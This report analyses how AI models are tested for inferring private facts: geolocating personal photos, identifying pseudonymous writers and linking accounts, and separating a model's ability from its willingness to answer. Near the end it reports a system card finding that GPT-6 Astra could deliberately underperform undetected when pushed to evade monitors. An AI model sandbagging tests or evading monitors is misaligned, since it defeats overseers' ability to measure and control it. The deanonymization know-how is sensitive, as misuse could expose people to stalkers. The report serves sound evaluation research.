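| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% | 16.5 bits |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 16.3 bits |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% | 16.3 bits |
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | 13.1 bits |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% | 12.2 bits |
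| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 3.9 bits |

The best models were two to three times as likely as the people to come within 1,850 feet. Most of their guesses were still several kilometres off, and o3 found the right census block, which is about street level, for only 34 photos. Allowing three guesses raised the share of photos placed within 1,850 feet to 20.1% for o3 and 22.0% for GPT-5. The distances in the table leave out extreme misses, so the models' typical errors were somewhat larger than the table shows.

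Reflections gave people little protection from o3, the best model. Its median error on the 46 photos involving reflections was 4.7 km, slightly lower than on the full test, while GPT-4.1's rose to 27 km.

GPT-4o seems the most accurate model by median error, but that median covers only the 13% of photos for which it gave a location, probably easy ones with an obvious clue. When Luo and colleagues asked in a different way, it also gave a location for 74% of the photos it had previously declined, with a median error of 15.5 km.

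### A worked Glare score

Glare combines how often a model answers with how far its answers narrow the search. The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the area that someone would have to search. The Earth has about 148 million square kilometres of land. An answer that narrows this to 148 square kilometres cuts the area by a factor of a million, which takes about 20 halvings, so it is worth about 20 bits. The full formula is:

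Glare = H(r) + r × log₂(148,000,000 / (π × median error × mean error))

r is the share of photos for which the model gives a location, and the errors are in kilometres. The formula uses the median error times the mean error in place of the square of a typical error, so the denominator is the area of a circle. H(r), which equals −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r), measures how hard it is to predict whether the model will answer.

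For o3, r is 0.808, the median error is 5.46 km and the mean error is 13.56 km. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The circle has an area of π × 5.46 × 13.56, or about 233 square kilometres.
2. Dividing 148 million by 233 gives about 636,000, which is 19.3 bits.
3. Multiplying by the answer rate of 0.808 gives 15.6 bits.
4. H(0.808) adds 0.7 bits, for a total of 16.3.

The paper reports the score as 1,628.5 bits, which is 100 times the value its formula gives. The circle for the human participants covers about 16,400 square kilometres, 70 times the area of the circle for o3.

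Glare uses all the land on Earth as its starting point, so a model gets a lot of credit for recognizing California, even though a stalker usually knows the state already. The state covers about 404,000 square kilometres, and a model that always answered but never narrowed the location beyond "California" would earn about 8.5 bits, half of o3's score. The score also combines exact hits and wide misses into one number, as a median does, and it reflects both ability and willingness to answer. GPT-4o scores far below the human participants because it rarely answered, although its answers were much more precise than theirs.

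Luo and colleagues include H(r) because they hold that any answer reveals something. It is an odd addition, because it is highest for a model that answers half the time and zero for one that always answers. It can never exceed one bit, so it makes little difference to the leading models.

### Which clues, and which tools

To find out what the models relied on, Luo and colleagues had o4-mini sort the clues in 596 answers that named the right metropolitan area. It found 102 kinds, and the most common included regional styles, architecture, plants, lighting, number plates, street signs and rubbish bins. Covering the decisive clue made the location harder to infer. In one case, o3 first named a particular church, but with a steel cross hidden it could name only the Chinese city of Suzhou. Covering one clue had little effect when several others remained.

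A list like this depends on models' stated reasons, which proved unreliable in the test with everyday videos. In the GeoGuessr comparison, the experts wrote down their reasoning for each image and then checked the models' explanations. James Hays, who led the work with Ritter, told Georgia Tech that the explanations contained many invented details, often consistent with the correct answer. Hays suspects that a model first recognizes the location, such as Italy, and then looks for supporting evidence.

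DoxBench uses mostly Californian photos because California offered a clear legal standard and lower costs. A model could do better or worse in places that appear less often in its training data. An earlier, much smaller version of the study covered more of the United States. It tested only o3, on 50 Google Maps street images of people near private homes in cities such as New York, Boston and Columbus. Luo and colleagues reported that 60% of the guesses fell within a mile and 84% within five miles. However, they tried four wordings for each image and kept the most accurate answer, which a stalker could not do without already knowing the location.

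The later version goes back to 50 images of this kind and picks one wording at random for each. With web search, o3 came within 1,850 feet for 17 of the images and had a median error of 1.1 km. Without search, it came that close for only eight and had a median error of 6.4 km. The gap is large, but the sample is small, and Google's street images are public, so search may help more with them than with a private snapshot. OpenAI's 2023 finding covered a model without web search, which o3 could use by 2025.

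### Tests outside the laboratory

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, published in February 2026, presents tests from a project with three universities and funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The charity concludes that widely available models can locate personal photos with "striking speed and accuracy" even without GPS data in the files, and that most people do not know this. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), which appears to come from the same project, compares 25 models on four sets of photos. Two are worldwide collections, one consists of street-level images, and one, the most relevant to privacy, resembles what people post on social media. The paper also counts the cases in which a model gives no answer, which a median would leave out.

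In June 2025, Bellingcat, a group of investigators who verify online photos and videos, ran 500 tests of models on 25 of its staff's holiday photos. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints the results of a second round two months later, which used 20 of the photos and graded answers from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode came first and was the only one of the 24 systems to recognize the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models had named another Dutch town with a Ferris wheel, and two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France.

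Bellingcat called GPT-5 a considerable downgrade from o4-mini-high, but GPT-5 did better than the ordinary o4-mini on DoxBench. With only 20 photos, a few lucky or unlucky guesses could explain the difference. The software around a model also affects its performance. Google's AI Mode ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 but did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deep Research feature. A developer that tests only the model without this software could miss what its product can do.

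### The models of late 2026

Developers have since begun to measure this ability in more detail. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of whether models can find people from fragmentary information, and says the results show the need for safeguards such as a new classifier. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* charts the accuracy of the models' guesses on 6,000 photos, by distance threshold and by median error. The company wrote that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos".

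The evidence for that claim has limits. The chart's figures for people come from an earlier study of GeoGuessr players by Haas and colleagues, so the people and the models were probably not tested on the same pictures. The 6,000 photos come from a public collection, and some of them may have been in a model's training data.

In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested the claim for Bellingcat on 52 unpublished photos. They made the task harder than in 2025 and asked each model for a single set of coordinates. They used both the GeoGuessr score and a logarithmic score, in which reducing the error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as reducing it from 500 km to 50 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km of the true location, and several models placed at least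 ten within 1 km.

Ten out of 52 is 19%, though with so few photos the true rate could be from about 11% to 32%. Postma and Ramalho conclude that the best models can narrow down an area faster than a person under some conditions, but that none comes close to finding the exact spot every time. OpenAI's 2023 statement may therefore still be true of most hard photos. It was never very reassuring, because a model's failures on other photos don't protect a person whose home is among the 19%.

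Comparisons between models can also mislead when test photos and reference data come from the same photographers. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in four of five standard collections of test photos, between 56% and 98% of the photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the matching reference data, which specialized location systems train on or search. Such a system can place a photo in Lisbon because it resembles the same photographer's other pictures of Lisbon, which would not help with a photo by someone whose pictures aren't in the data.

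Jiang and colleagues separated the photographers and ran the tests again. They also removed the same number of pictures at random to check whether a smaller dataset explained any change. On a large set of street-level images, PLONK, a specialized system, named the correct country for 73% of photos before the photographers were separated and 47% afterward. Random removal made almost no difference to any system. Two general models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, rose to first and second place. The old rankings had made specialized systems look like the main threat to privacy, but a general model that anyone can use was better at locating photos by unfamiliar photographers. Some doubt remains because the companies may have trained their models on these public pictures too.

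### A journalist and a stalker

A model that can locate a photo by comparing rooflines, signs and hills can help a journalist check whether a picture of an air strike shows the town it is said to show. The same comparison can help a stalker find out where a woman lives from a selfie she took on her balcony. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted in Willison (2025), compares the new models to an electric whisk, which does the same job as a hand whisk but faster, and adds that the user still has to check the result.

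A test can measure some of the difference between what the two users need from a model. A journalist needs one correct location and reasons that others can verify, because publishing a false location may do serious harm. The accuracy of a single guess, together with the reliability of the model's reasons, is a better measure of its value to the journalist. A stalker can check several streets and may already know the city, so the model's accuracy over several guesses, when it is told the city in advance, would better measure the danger to the woman. DoxBench reports results for three guesses, but none of these tests appears to supply the city.

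Testers can also compare how a model treats different photos, such as by checking whether it declines more often when a picture shows someone at home. But a photo's content is weak evidence of why someone is asking about it. Pictures of a war often show people outside their houses, and a photo from the woman's balcony might show only the view. Luo and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, a Meta filter that judges whether requests are safe, and it approved every photo, whatever the level of risk. When instructed to protect privacy, the models refused harmless requests and still answered risky ones.

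A tester could add a stated purpose to each request and see whether the answers change. That would measure how the model responds to a claim, not whether it can recognize a stalker, who could claim to be a journalist. The most useful evidence may be the pattern of requests over time. An account that submits one woman's photos every week looks different from a newsroom's, but a benchmark of separate photos cannot test whether anyone would notice the difference.

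## Identifying a person from their writing

Someone who writes under a pseudonym can reveal their identity through their writing style, their topics, or facts they mention in passing. Researchers use the word "deanonymization" for several tasks, and a model that does well on one may fail at another.

| Task | What the model gets | What the answer mostly rests on | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an author from a list | One text, plus candidate names or samples of their writing | Style and subject matter | Not needed |
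| Naming an author with no list | One text | Style, content, and what the model learned about the writer in training | Not used in the main tests |
| Linking accounts | Many posts from one account, plus other profiles or access to the web | Facts the person disclosed, such as jobs, places and hobbies | Used in some tests |

Naming can identify the author of a single unsigned text, but only if the model's training data included that person's writing. Linking can also work for people who were absent from the training data, though it needs a longer history of posts.

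### Choosing from a list

Style is hard to test separately from content because people tend to return to the same subjects. In AIDBench, Wen and colleagues dealt with this by showing models pairs of opinion pieces from the *Guardian* and asking whether one person wrote both. Pairs by the same author always covered different topics, and pairs by different authors always shared a topic, so a model that judged by topic would go wrong. They used 200 pairs at a time and varied how many were by the same author. GPT-4-turbo, the best model overall, scored as follows:

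| Pairs by the same author | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 150 of 200 | 90% | 49% |
| 100 of 200 | 74% | 51% |
| 50 of 200 | 46% | 55% |

The model's ability hardly changed. In each version it found about half of the true pairs and wrongly matched roughly one in five of the others. Precision fell because true pairs became rarer, as in the earlier illness example. If only one pair in a hundred were by the same author, precision would be below 3% at the same error rates. Another model, Baichuan2, labelled almost every pair a match. Its recall was about 96% in the last version, but its precision was 25%, equal to the share of true pairs.

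Subject matter seems to help models identify an author when it is a fair clue. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo research papers by five authors, its first pick was by the right author 70% of the time, compared with 53% when they told it to ignore the topic and 18% for random guessing. They tested only ten groups of authors, so the difference between the two instructions could be due to chance.

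The choice of other candidates also affects the score. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave a model the title and abstract of a paper and a list of possible authors. The true author stayed on the model's shortlist 84.1% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. But a model can tell a chemist's abstract from an economist's from the topic alone. Staying on a shortlist is also a much weaker result than identification, and the study describes its result as narrowing the possible authors.

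A list of candidate names can help a strong model even when the list is very long. Desai and colleagues studied confidential reviews from ICML 2020 and gave Claude Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. The model named the right reviewer for 76% of 2,000 reviews, up from 55% without the list. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. When the right name was on the list, the model picked it about nine times in ten.

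Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, show how much harder it is to identify a writer without a list of candidates. They built an agent, a model that works through several steps and can use tools, to identify who wrote news articles. It calculates figures such as average sentence length and the share of words that occur only once, which GPT-4.1 uses to compare texts.

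When the agent had to decide whether a particular journalist wrote an article, it reached an F1 score of 0.83 with 500 samples of that journalist's work. With ten samples it scored 0.67, the same as answering "yes" every time, because half of the test articles were by that journalist. When it had to tell ten journalists apart, the score fell to 0.36.

The agent then had to find the candidates itself. When it searched the web and listed 20 names, the real author was among them for only 1.2% of articles, and it never identified anyone this way. With a prepared database of journalists, the real author was on the list 78% of the time, but the agent ranked that person first for only 7.8% of all articles. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and current ones would probably do better. Someone quoting only one of these figures could make the same agent look dangerous or harmless.

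### Kelsey Piper's test

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper described in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* how she gave Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column and asked who wrote them. The passage discussed a Ukrainian television comedy. Claude named Piper, while ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known writers on similar subjects.

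To make sure that Claude had no information about who was asking, Piper turned off the memory feature and used incognito mode. She also had a friend repeat the test on his computer, and ran it through the developer interface instead of the chat app. Claude gave the same answer each time. Such controls matter because saved information can change the answer. When one reader tried the passage, Claude at first kept suggesting other writers, most of whom appeared in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the preferences, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

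Claude also named Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT also identified her from the review and the essay. The essay was about competitive debating, which Piper concedes may have been a clue. Her other texts were further from her usual subjects, so style more likely explains those identifications, though even a film review reveals opinions and interests.

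The test failed on Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. But Claude's wrong guesses were sometimes people the writer knew. Given one friend's messages, it named Piper and another member of the same chat group. Piper attributes this to people picking up writing habits from their social circle. The friends may also have been discussing subjects that the better-known members of the group write about.

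### The replications

Other writers soon repeated the test, with varying care. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, who tested Claude on her unpublished fiction. To identify her, Claude needed 1,441 words of a romance novel from almost 20 years earlier and 1,132 words of a newer science fiction novel. With a eulogy to her mother, it needed as few as 124 words for some passages. She had removed some, but not all, of the biographical details from the eulogy. She tried shorter and shorter passages until the model failed, so 124 words is a best case, not a typical requirement.

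Tom Chivers of the news site Semafor also got a correct answer from Claude, but he used part of his 2019 book, according to *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). Claude may have memorized the book, so his result is weak evidence that it can recognize the author of a new text.

In *Claude knows who you are*, the programmer Patrick Stevens reports that Claude reliably named him from a newly written passage about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he thinks he had barely mentioned online. He describes himself as a minor online writer, and Claude said it did not know who he was when asked directly. In a long introduction to his request, however, he told the model that the writer had published work and that it had identified him before. Stevens checked that Claude could not name him from the introduction alone, but the introduction may still have narrowed the possibilities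 enough for Claude to identify him from the passage.

These trials show that Claude Opus 4.7 could name some people from new writing. Piper's case is strong because the model gave the same unlikely answer for several unpublished texts, and she checked that it was not using her account. But the trials can't show how often the method works. The people who tried it were mostly professional writers, and someone whose test failed had little reason to publish an article about it. If it worked for 25 of 500 writers who tried it, readers might hear only from those 25.

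The trials also lack a count of false alarms. One of Piper's readers suggested that Claude might favour her name because she has a history of asking AI models to guess authors. If a model answered "Kelsey Piper" for many essays by other people, it would be right about hers without being able to tell her writing from theirs. To rule this out, a tester would need to give the model similar texts by other writers and count how often it wrongly named her.

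### Systematic tests of later models

Desai and colleagues ran a much larger test in late 2026, using 18,677 texts that were either confidential or too recent for the models to have memorized. The models had no candidate list, web access or writing samples. On 15,136 ICML reviews, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Gemini 4 Argon and 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

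On Reddit, the right answer was the username behind a comment. Fable 5.2 named it for 31% of 1,258 comments and Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, for 17%. Accuracy rose steeply with how much the person had posted in the same forum over a year:

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
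| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Fiction followed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-rating site, compared with 4% of stories by people with no profile there. So Piper's experience with her friends was typical. Whether a model can identify an author depends more on how much of their writing is online than on whether the particular text is new.

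The Reddit figures probably overstate the risk to an average user. Every comment contained at least 200 words, and the researchers picked forums likely to have enough long posts. Very active users also contributed more of the comments, and when each user counts equally, Fable 5.2's accuracy drops from 31% to 24%. A username is also not a legal name, so someone would still have to link the account to a real person.

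Fable 5.2 identified writers less often from short texts, naming the author of 14% of the 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. Part of this difference may come from differences in who writes short and long stories. The results still suggest that being recognized from about 125 words, as Piper and McArdle were, is unusual even among published writers.

Running the Reddit test five times showed that the correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses. Fable 5.2 was right all five times on 25% of the comments and wrong all five times on 63%, and its results varied on the other 12%. Longer reasoning helped more than repeated attempts, but mainly for users who were slightly familiar to the model. On the few accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. A tester who used only the lowest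 setting would have concluded that those people were fairly safe from identification.

Desai and colleagues also examined what makes authors identifiable. For published reviews of journal articles, Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 28% of the time from the full review, but only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed article. The article's topic was therefore rarely enough, and most identifications depended on the review itself, which contains the reviewer's opinions and references as well as their style. Fable 5.2 correctly named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the others.

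Paraphrasing made peer reviewers much harder to identify but helped less on Reddit, where Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%. Zhang and Zhang found that ordinary paraphrasing reduced their agent's F1 score for a single journalist only from 0.83 to 0.76, while rewriting aimed at the features that had identified the journalist reduced it to 0.56. Neither kind of rewriting would help someone whose text mentions an experience that only one person has had.

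### Linking accounts by what people disclose

A person can change their writing style but still mention the same job, city and hobbies. Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could use such facts to connect a pseudonymous account to a real identity. To prevent misuse, they described their method only in general terms and did not publish the agent, its exact instructions or its tool settings.

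The ground truth came from 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which give their real names and careers. A model summarized each user's posts, removing names, web addresses, usernames and other direct identifiers but keeping broader details such as institutions and interests. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all of the rest. Its recall was 67% and its precision 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users, identifying 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and nine of 36 people who had posted about software careers, with one wrong answer. Lermen and colleagues think the second group was harder because many people in it discussed their careers in generic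 terms.

It is difficult to tell how much of this success came from the model and how much from the search engine. For a more controlled test, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users, without searching the web. The process had four stages:

1. A model turns each person's posts or profile into a short description.
2. Software finds the candidates whose descriptions are most similar.
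3. A model compares the closest candidates and chooses one or none.
4. Each proposed match gets a confidence score, so that the user of the system can discard doubtful ones.

The table gives the share of the 987 people matched correctly when the confidence cut-off was set for 90% or 99% precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
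| Descriptions and similarity search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Adding comparison by a model, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Adding comparison by a model, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The similarity search could find plausible candidates but poorly separated certain matches from uncertain ones. The comparison stage fixed much of that, so it made the biggest difference at 99% precision. Extra reasoning helped only at the stricter precision levels.

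The classical method, adapted from the one Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix ratings, compared lists of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. The original worked on exact ratings and dates, so the adaptation unsurprisingly did badly with facts scattered through forum posts. The gap between 0.1% and 45.1% shows that older automatic methods could not do this job, but it does not show how the models compare with a skilled human investigator.

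The 45.1% figure is also sensitive to a few errors. At that level the system makes about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones. One or two more mistakes would force a higher cut-off and could lower recall a lot. In a separate analysis of the same 89,000 users, the paper reports 33.0% recall at 99% precision.

To test the confidence stage, Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to match the two parts among 10,000 candidates. Recall at 99% precision rose from 20% to 38% when a model compared the proposed matches with one another and ranked them from most to least convincing. This did not help in another test that linked people's comments in a general film forum to their comments in more specialized ones.

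In the film test, the system matched users more often when they had disclosed more. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### The interviewed scientists

Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on people who had not revealed their identities. Anthropic had published transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, after removing some identifying details. The researcher Tianshi Li had already examined 24 of these scientists and identified six by matching the projects they described to published papers. Lermen and colleagues selected 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them and declined or abstained on the other 22.

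Nobody had a list of the right answers, so the researchers checked the 11 matches by hand. They rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the scientists' academic profiles, and accepted nine. Some of those nine could still be wrong, because two scientists may have worked on similar projects and a short interview can fit the wrong person by chance. The result also comes from scientists, who are easier to identify than people in most jobs because a description of their research can lead straight to a paper with their names on it.

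### Candidate pools and missing matches

More candidates mean more chances for a false match. Suppose a system compares an anonymous account with every candidate. It accepts the right person half the time and wrongly accepts one unrelated person in 10,000. Among 1,000 candidates, it will produce, on average, 0.5 correct matches and 0.1 false ones, so about 83% of its matches are right. Among 100,000 candidates, it will produce 0.5 correct matches and 10 false ones, so only about 5% are right.

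A system can limit false matches by considering only the best candidate and requiring stronger evidence as the pool grows, but it will then identify fewer people. When Lermen and colleagues held precision at 90% in the LinkedIn test, recall fell slowly, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. By extending the trend, they estimate recall of about 45% with a million candidates, but nobody has tested a pool of that size.

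There may also be no match to find. The person behind an anonymous account may have no LinkedIn page, or may be missing from the attacker's collection. Every profile in the LinkedIn test had a true match. To see what happens otherwise, Lermen and colleagues used this formula:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and M is the share that it matches to the wrong person. N is the share of the accounts without a match for which the system names somebody.

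The table applies the formula to three invented systems. The first always names someone (T = 60%, M = 40%, N = 100%). The second abstains when its confidence is low (T = 50%, M = 5%, N = 5%). The third answers only when its confidence is very high (T = 20%, M = 0.1%, N = 0.1%).

| Accounts with a match in the pool | Precision, always answers | Precision, abstains when unsure | Precision, answers only when very sure |
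|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 6% | 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 9% | 67% |

The first system finds the most people but is nearly useless when matches are rare, because it names someone for every account that has no match. The third misses four out of five people, but its answers are usually right until matches become very rare. A test that forces a model to answer every time therefore doesn't measure its ability to withhold an answer, which matters a great deal in practice.

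Some current models can judge well when to avoid a confident guess. In the naming test by Desai and colleagues, only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers on public texts gave a wrong name with a stated confidence of 80% or more. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figure was 5.1%, about the same as its overall accuracy.

Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their system could still find about 9% of matchable Reddit users at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to support this claim. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included only 5,000 such people, so even one wrong answer would have put the error rate far above that limit. A test with no wrong answers would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about three in 5,000, which would put precision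 under 2%.

Identifying a writer is much easier when starting from a short list of candidates. Piper's example is an employer who wants to know who wrote an anonymous review of the company on Glassdoor, a site where staff rate their workplaces. The author is almost certainly one of a few hundred current or former employees, and the employer may have emails from all of them. A model might identify the author within this group even if it could never do so among a million strangers.

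### People who are careful

Lermen and colleagues say that their edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link their accounts are not trying to hide. Splitting one Reddit account's history in two has a similar weakness, because a person who keeps a separate account for private matters may discuss different subjects on it and avoid personal details. The researchers did not try to unmask truly pseudonymous users of either site, both for ethical reasons and because they could not have checked the answers.

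They accept that their recall estimate may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for other people, because a well-calibrated system would abstain when it finds too little evidence. Even if that is right, precision would not stay the same. Suppose the agent tried to identify 338 careful users, got only 34 right, and made 25 mistakes, as many as before. Its precision would fall from 90% to 58%, because 25 of its 59 identifications would be wrong.

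## What a model can infer, what it will say and what it uses silently

In the experiment with the interviewed scientists, Lermen and colleagues' agent gave no name for 22 of the 33. It may have found too little evidence, or found a good candidate and declined to name them, and a tester who sees only the missing answer cannot tell which. A model can also use an inference to answer another question without stating it. Testers therefore need to measure separately what a model can infer, what it will say and what it uses silently.

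| Quantity | What it measures | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | How often the model would be right if it gave its best answer | Accuracy tests that prevent refusals or account for them |
| Willingness | How often the model answers when someone asks | Refusal rate on ordinary questions |
| Silent use | How much an unstated inference changes the model's other answers | The same request with one clue changed |

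Suppose a user's messages suggest that they are over 70. One assistant declines to guess their age but recommends simpler phones to them than to other people. Another guesses correctly when asked and recommends the same phones to everyone. The first would do better on a refusal test, although only the first treats the user differently because of their age.

A model's ability to answer is easiest to distinguish from its willingness when a company releases the same model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. If Fable declines a biology question that Mythos answers, the refusal doesn't show that Fable lacks the knowledge.

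### GPT-4V's paired tests

In its 2023 account of GPT-4V, OpenAI reported both accuracy and refusals. In the accuracy tests, the model had to pick the right answer from five options. In the refusal tests, OpenAI measured how often the model declined risky requests.

| Subject | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Who a person is | Tested; 0% after refusal training | More than 98% |
| Gender, race and age | Tested; similar for all three | Training to refuse most requests |
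| Ungrounded inferences | Not tested | 100% |
| Where a photo was taken | Tested; usually no finer than the city | Not tested |

OpenAI tested how well GPT-4V recognized gender, race and age to check its fairness, since older face-analysis systems had worked worse for some races than for others. The results include the best and worst scores for any group. Equal accuracy is fairer, but it also means that the model exposes everyone's private traits about equally. OpenAI then trained GPT-4V to refuse most of these requests, so most users would never have seen the ability that these scores measure.

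OpenAI tested identification with photos of celebrities, members of Congress and, to represent less public people, its own employees. It measured whether the model could name a prominent person from a single picture, which requires having learned the link between face and name in training, and whether it could find a person among other pictures when given a reference photo. The second skill matters more for private individuals because the model needs no prior knowledge of them. Anyone with one labelled photo of a neighbour already has the name and could use the model to look for that neighbour in other pictures.

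After training, GPT-4V refused more than 98% of identification requests, and OpenAI wrote that it could "steer its accuracy rate to 0%". A score of zero must come from refusals, because random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time. If refusals count as wrong answers, a refusal rate above 98% keeps accuracy below 2% regardless of how many faces the model can recognize. The low accuracy therefore doesn't mean GPT-4V had lost the ability to recognize faces.

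The underlying ability still matters because the same model can have different rules in different products. OpenAI was working on a way for the Be My Eyes app to describe people's faces to blind users without naming them, while GPT-4V refused most questions about age or race elsewhere. So a refusal rate measured in one product does not predict what another product built on the same model will reveal.

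For ungrounded inferences, OpenAI reported a refusal rate of 100% but no accuracy figure. That fits its view that a picture typically cannot answer such questions, but it leaves open how often GPT-4V could have guessed a person's job. A refusal count can also miss what else the model writes when it refuses. A long refusal might give away the guess by mentioning that the woman in the picture is wearing a stethoscope. OpenAI separately checked whether refusals were concise, and only 50% of those for ungrounded inferences were, up from 7.5% before the extra training.

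### How far plain questions understate ability

In Tömekçe and colleagues' test on Reddit photos, rephrasing the questions increased GPT-4V's accuracy from 20.6% to 77.6%, a gain of 57 points. Avoiding refusals accounts for less than half of that gain. The model refused 54.5% of the plain questions and was right on about 45% of those it answered. If it had answered all of them equally well, its score would have risen by 25 points. The other 32 points came from better answers, assuming the refused questions were no easier than the rest, which nobody has checked.

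A tester could get an upper limit on a model's ability by counting every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, does this for a test of practical laboratory knowledge to avoid underestimating the model. Experts scored 80%. The model scored just above 80% when refusals and deliberately incomplete answers counted as successes, and below 80% when they did not. A reader who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model was worse than the experts, which may be false.

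For the Reddit photos, the same method gives a range from 20.6% to 75.1%. With the better phrasing, GPT-4V scored 77.6%, which is above that range. Counting refusals as successes corrects for the questions a model declines, but not for careless or vague answers to the others, so a tester has to improve those answers too.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the best performance a model can achieve. For inferences about people, the simplest method is forced choice, which also gives a known score for pure guessing.

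That known score lets a tester estimate how often the model had real information. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with five options. If it knows the answer for a share *k* of the people and guesses at random for the rest, then:

0.60 = k + (1 − k) × 0.20

This gives k = 0.50, so the model inferred the answer for half of the people and guessed correctly by chance for another 10%. Real guesses are rarely random, though, and a model that guessed the most common answer would be correct by chance more often.

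The order of the options can matter as well. When outside testers showed GPT-4V the flags of several states and asked which one to move to, OpenAI found that the model favoured whichever flag came first. A tester who always listed the correct answer first would overestimate such a model's accuracy. Shuffling the options and averaging the results corrects for this bias.

Some models can also report the probability of each possible answer, which contains more information than the answer alone. Suppose a tester offers four age bands and a fifth option, "cannot tell". The model gives "cannot tell" a probability of 90%, one age band 7%, and the other three 1% each. Its visible answer will nearly always be "cannot tell". But if the tester rescales the probabilities of the four age bands to add up to 100%, one band gets 70%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random.

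A strong preference for one age band doesn't show that the model can infer age, because it may put 70% on the same band for everybody. The tester has to repeat the calculation for many people and compare the results with their true ages. The rescaled figures may also understate the model's ability, since training that discourages guesses about age could change the balance between the four bands as well as lowering the probability of all four.

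Developers can also test a version of the model with less safety training, often called a helpful-only model, which outsiders usually can't access. Because this version refuses less, its score comes closer to measuring ability alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports using such a version to measure how effectively the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It was more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.

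Developers can also give the model more time to reason. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.5 Instant at a higher reasoning effort than customers get, to find the model's maximum ability. OpenAI still describes its biology and cybersecurity results as a lower bound, because better tools or further training could improve them. Reports of personal inference tests should include the same warning, since extra reasoning helped Fable 5.2 identify some Reddit users in Desai and colleagues' study.

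All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI has mostly seen such evasion when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the finding is not evidence that Astra hides abilities in ordinary tests. But a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

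### Demographics inside the model

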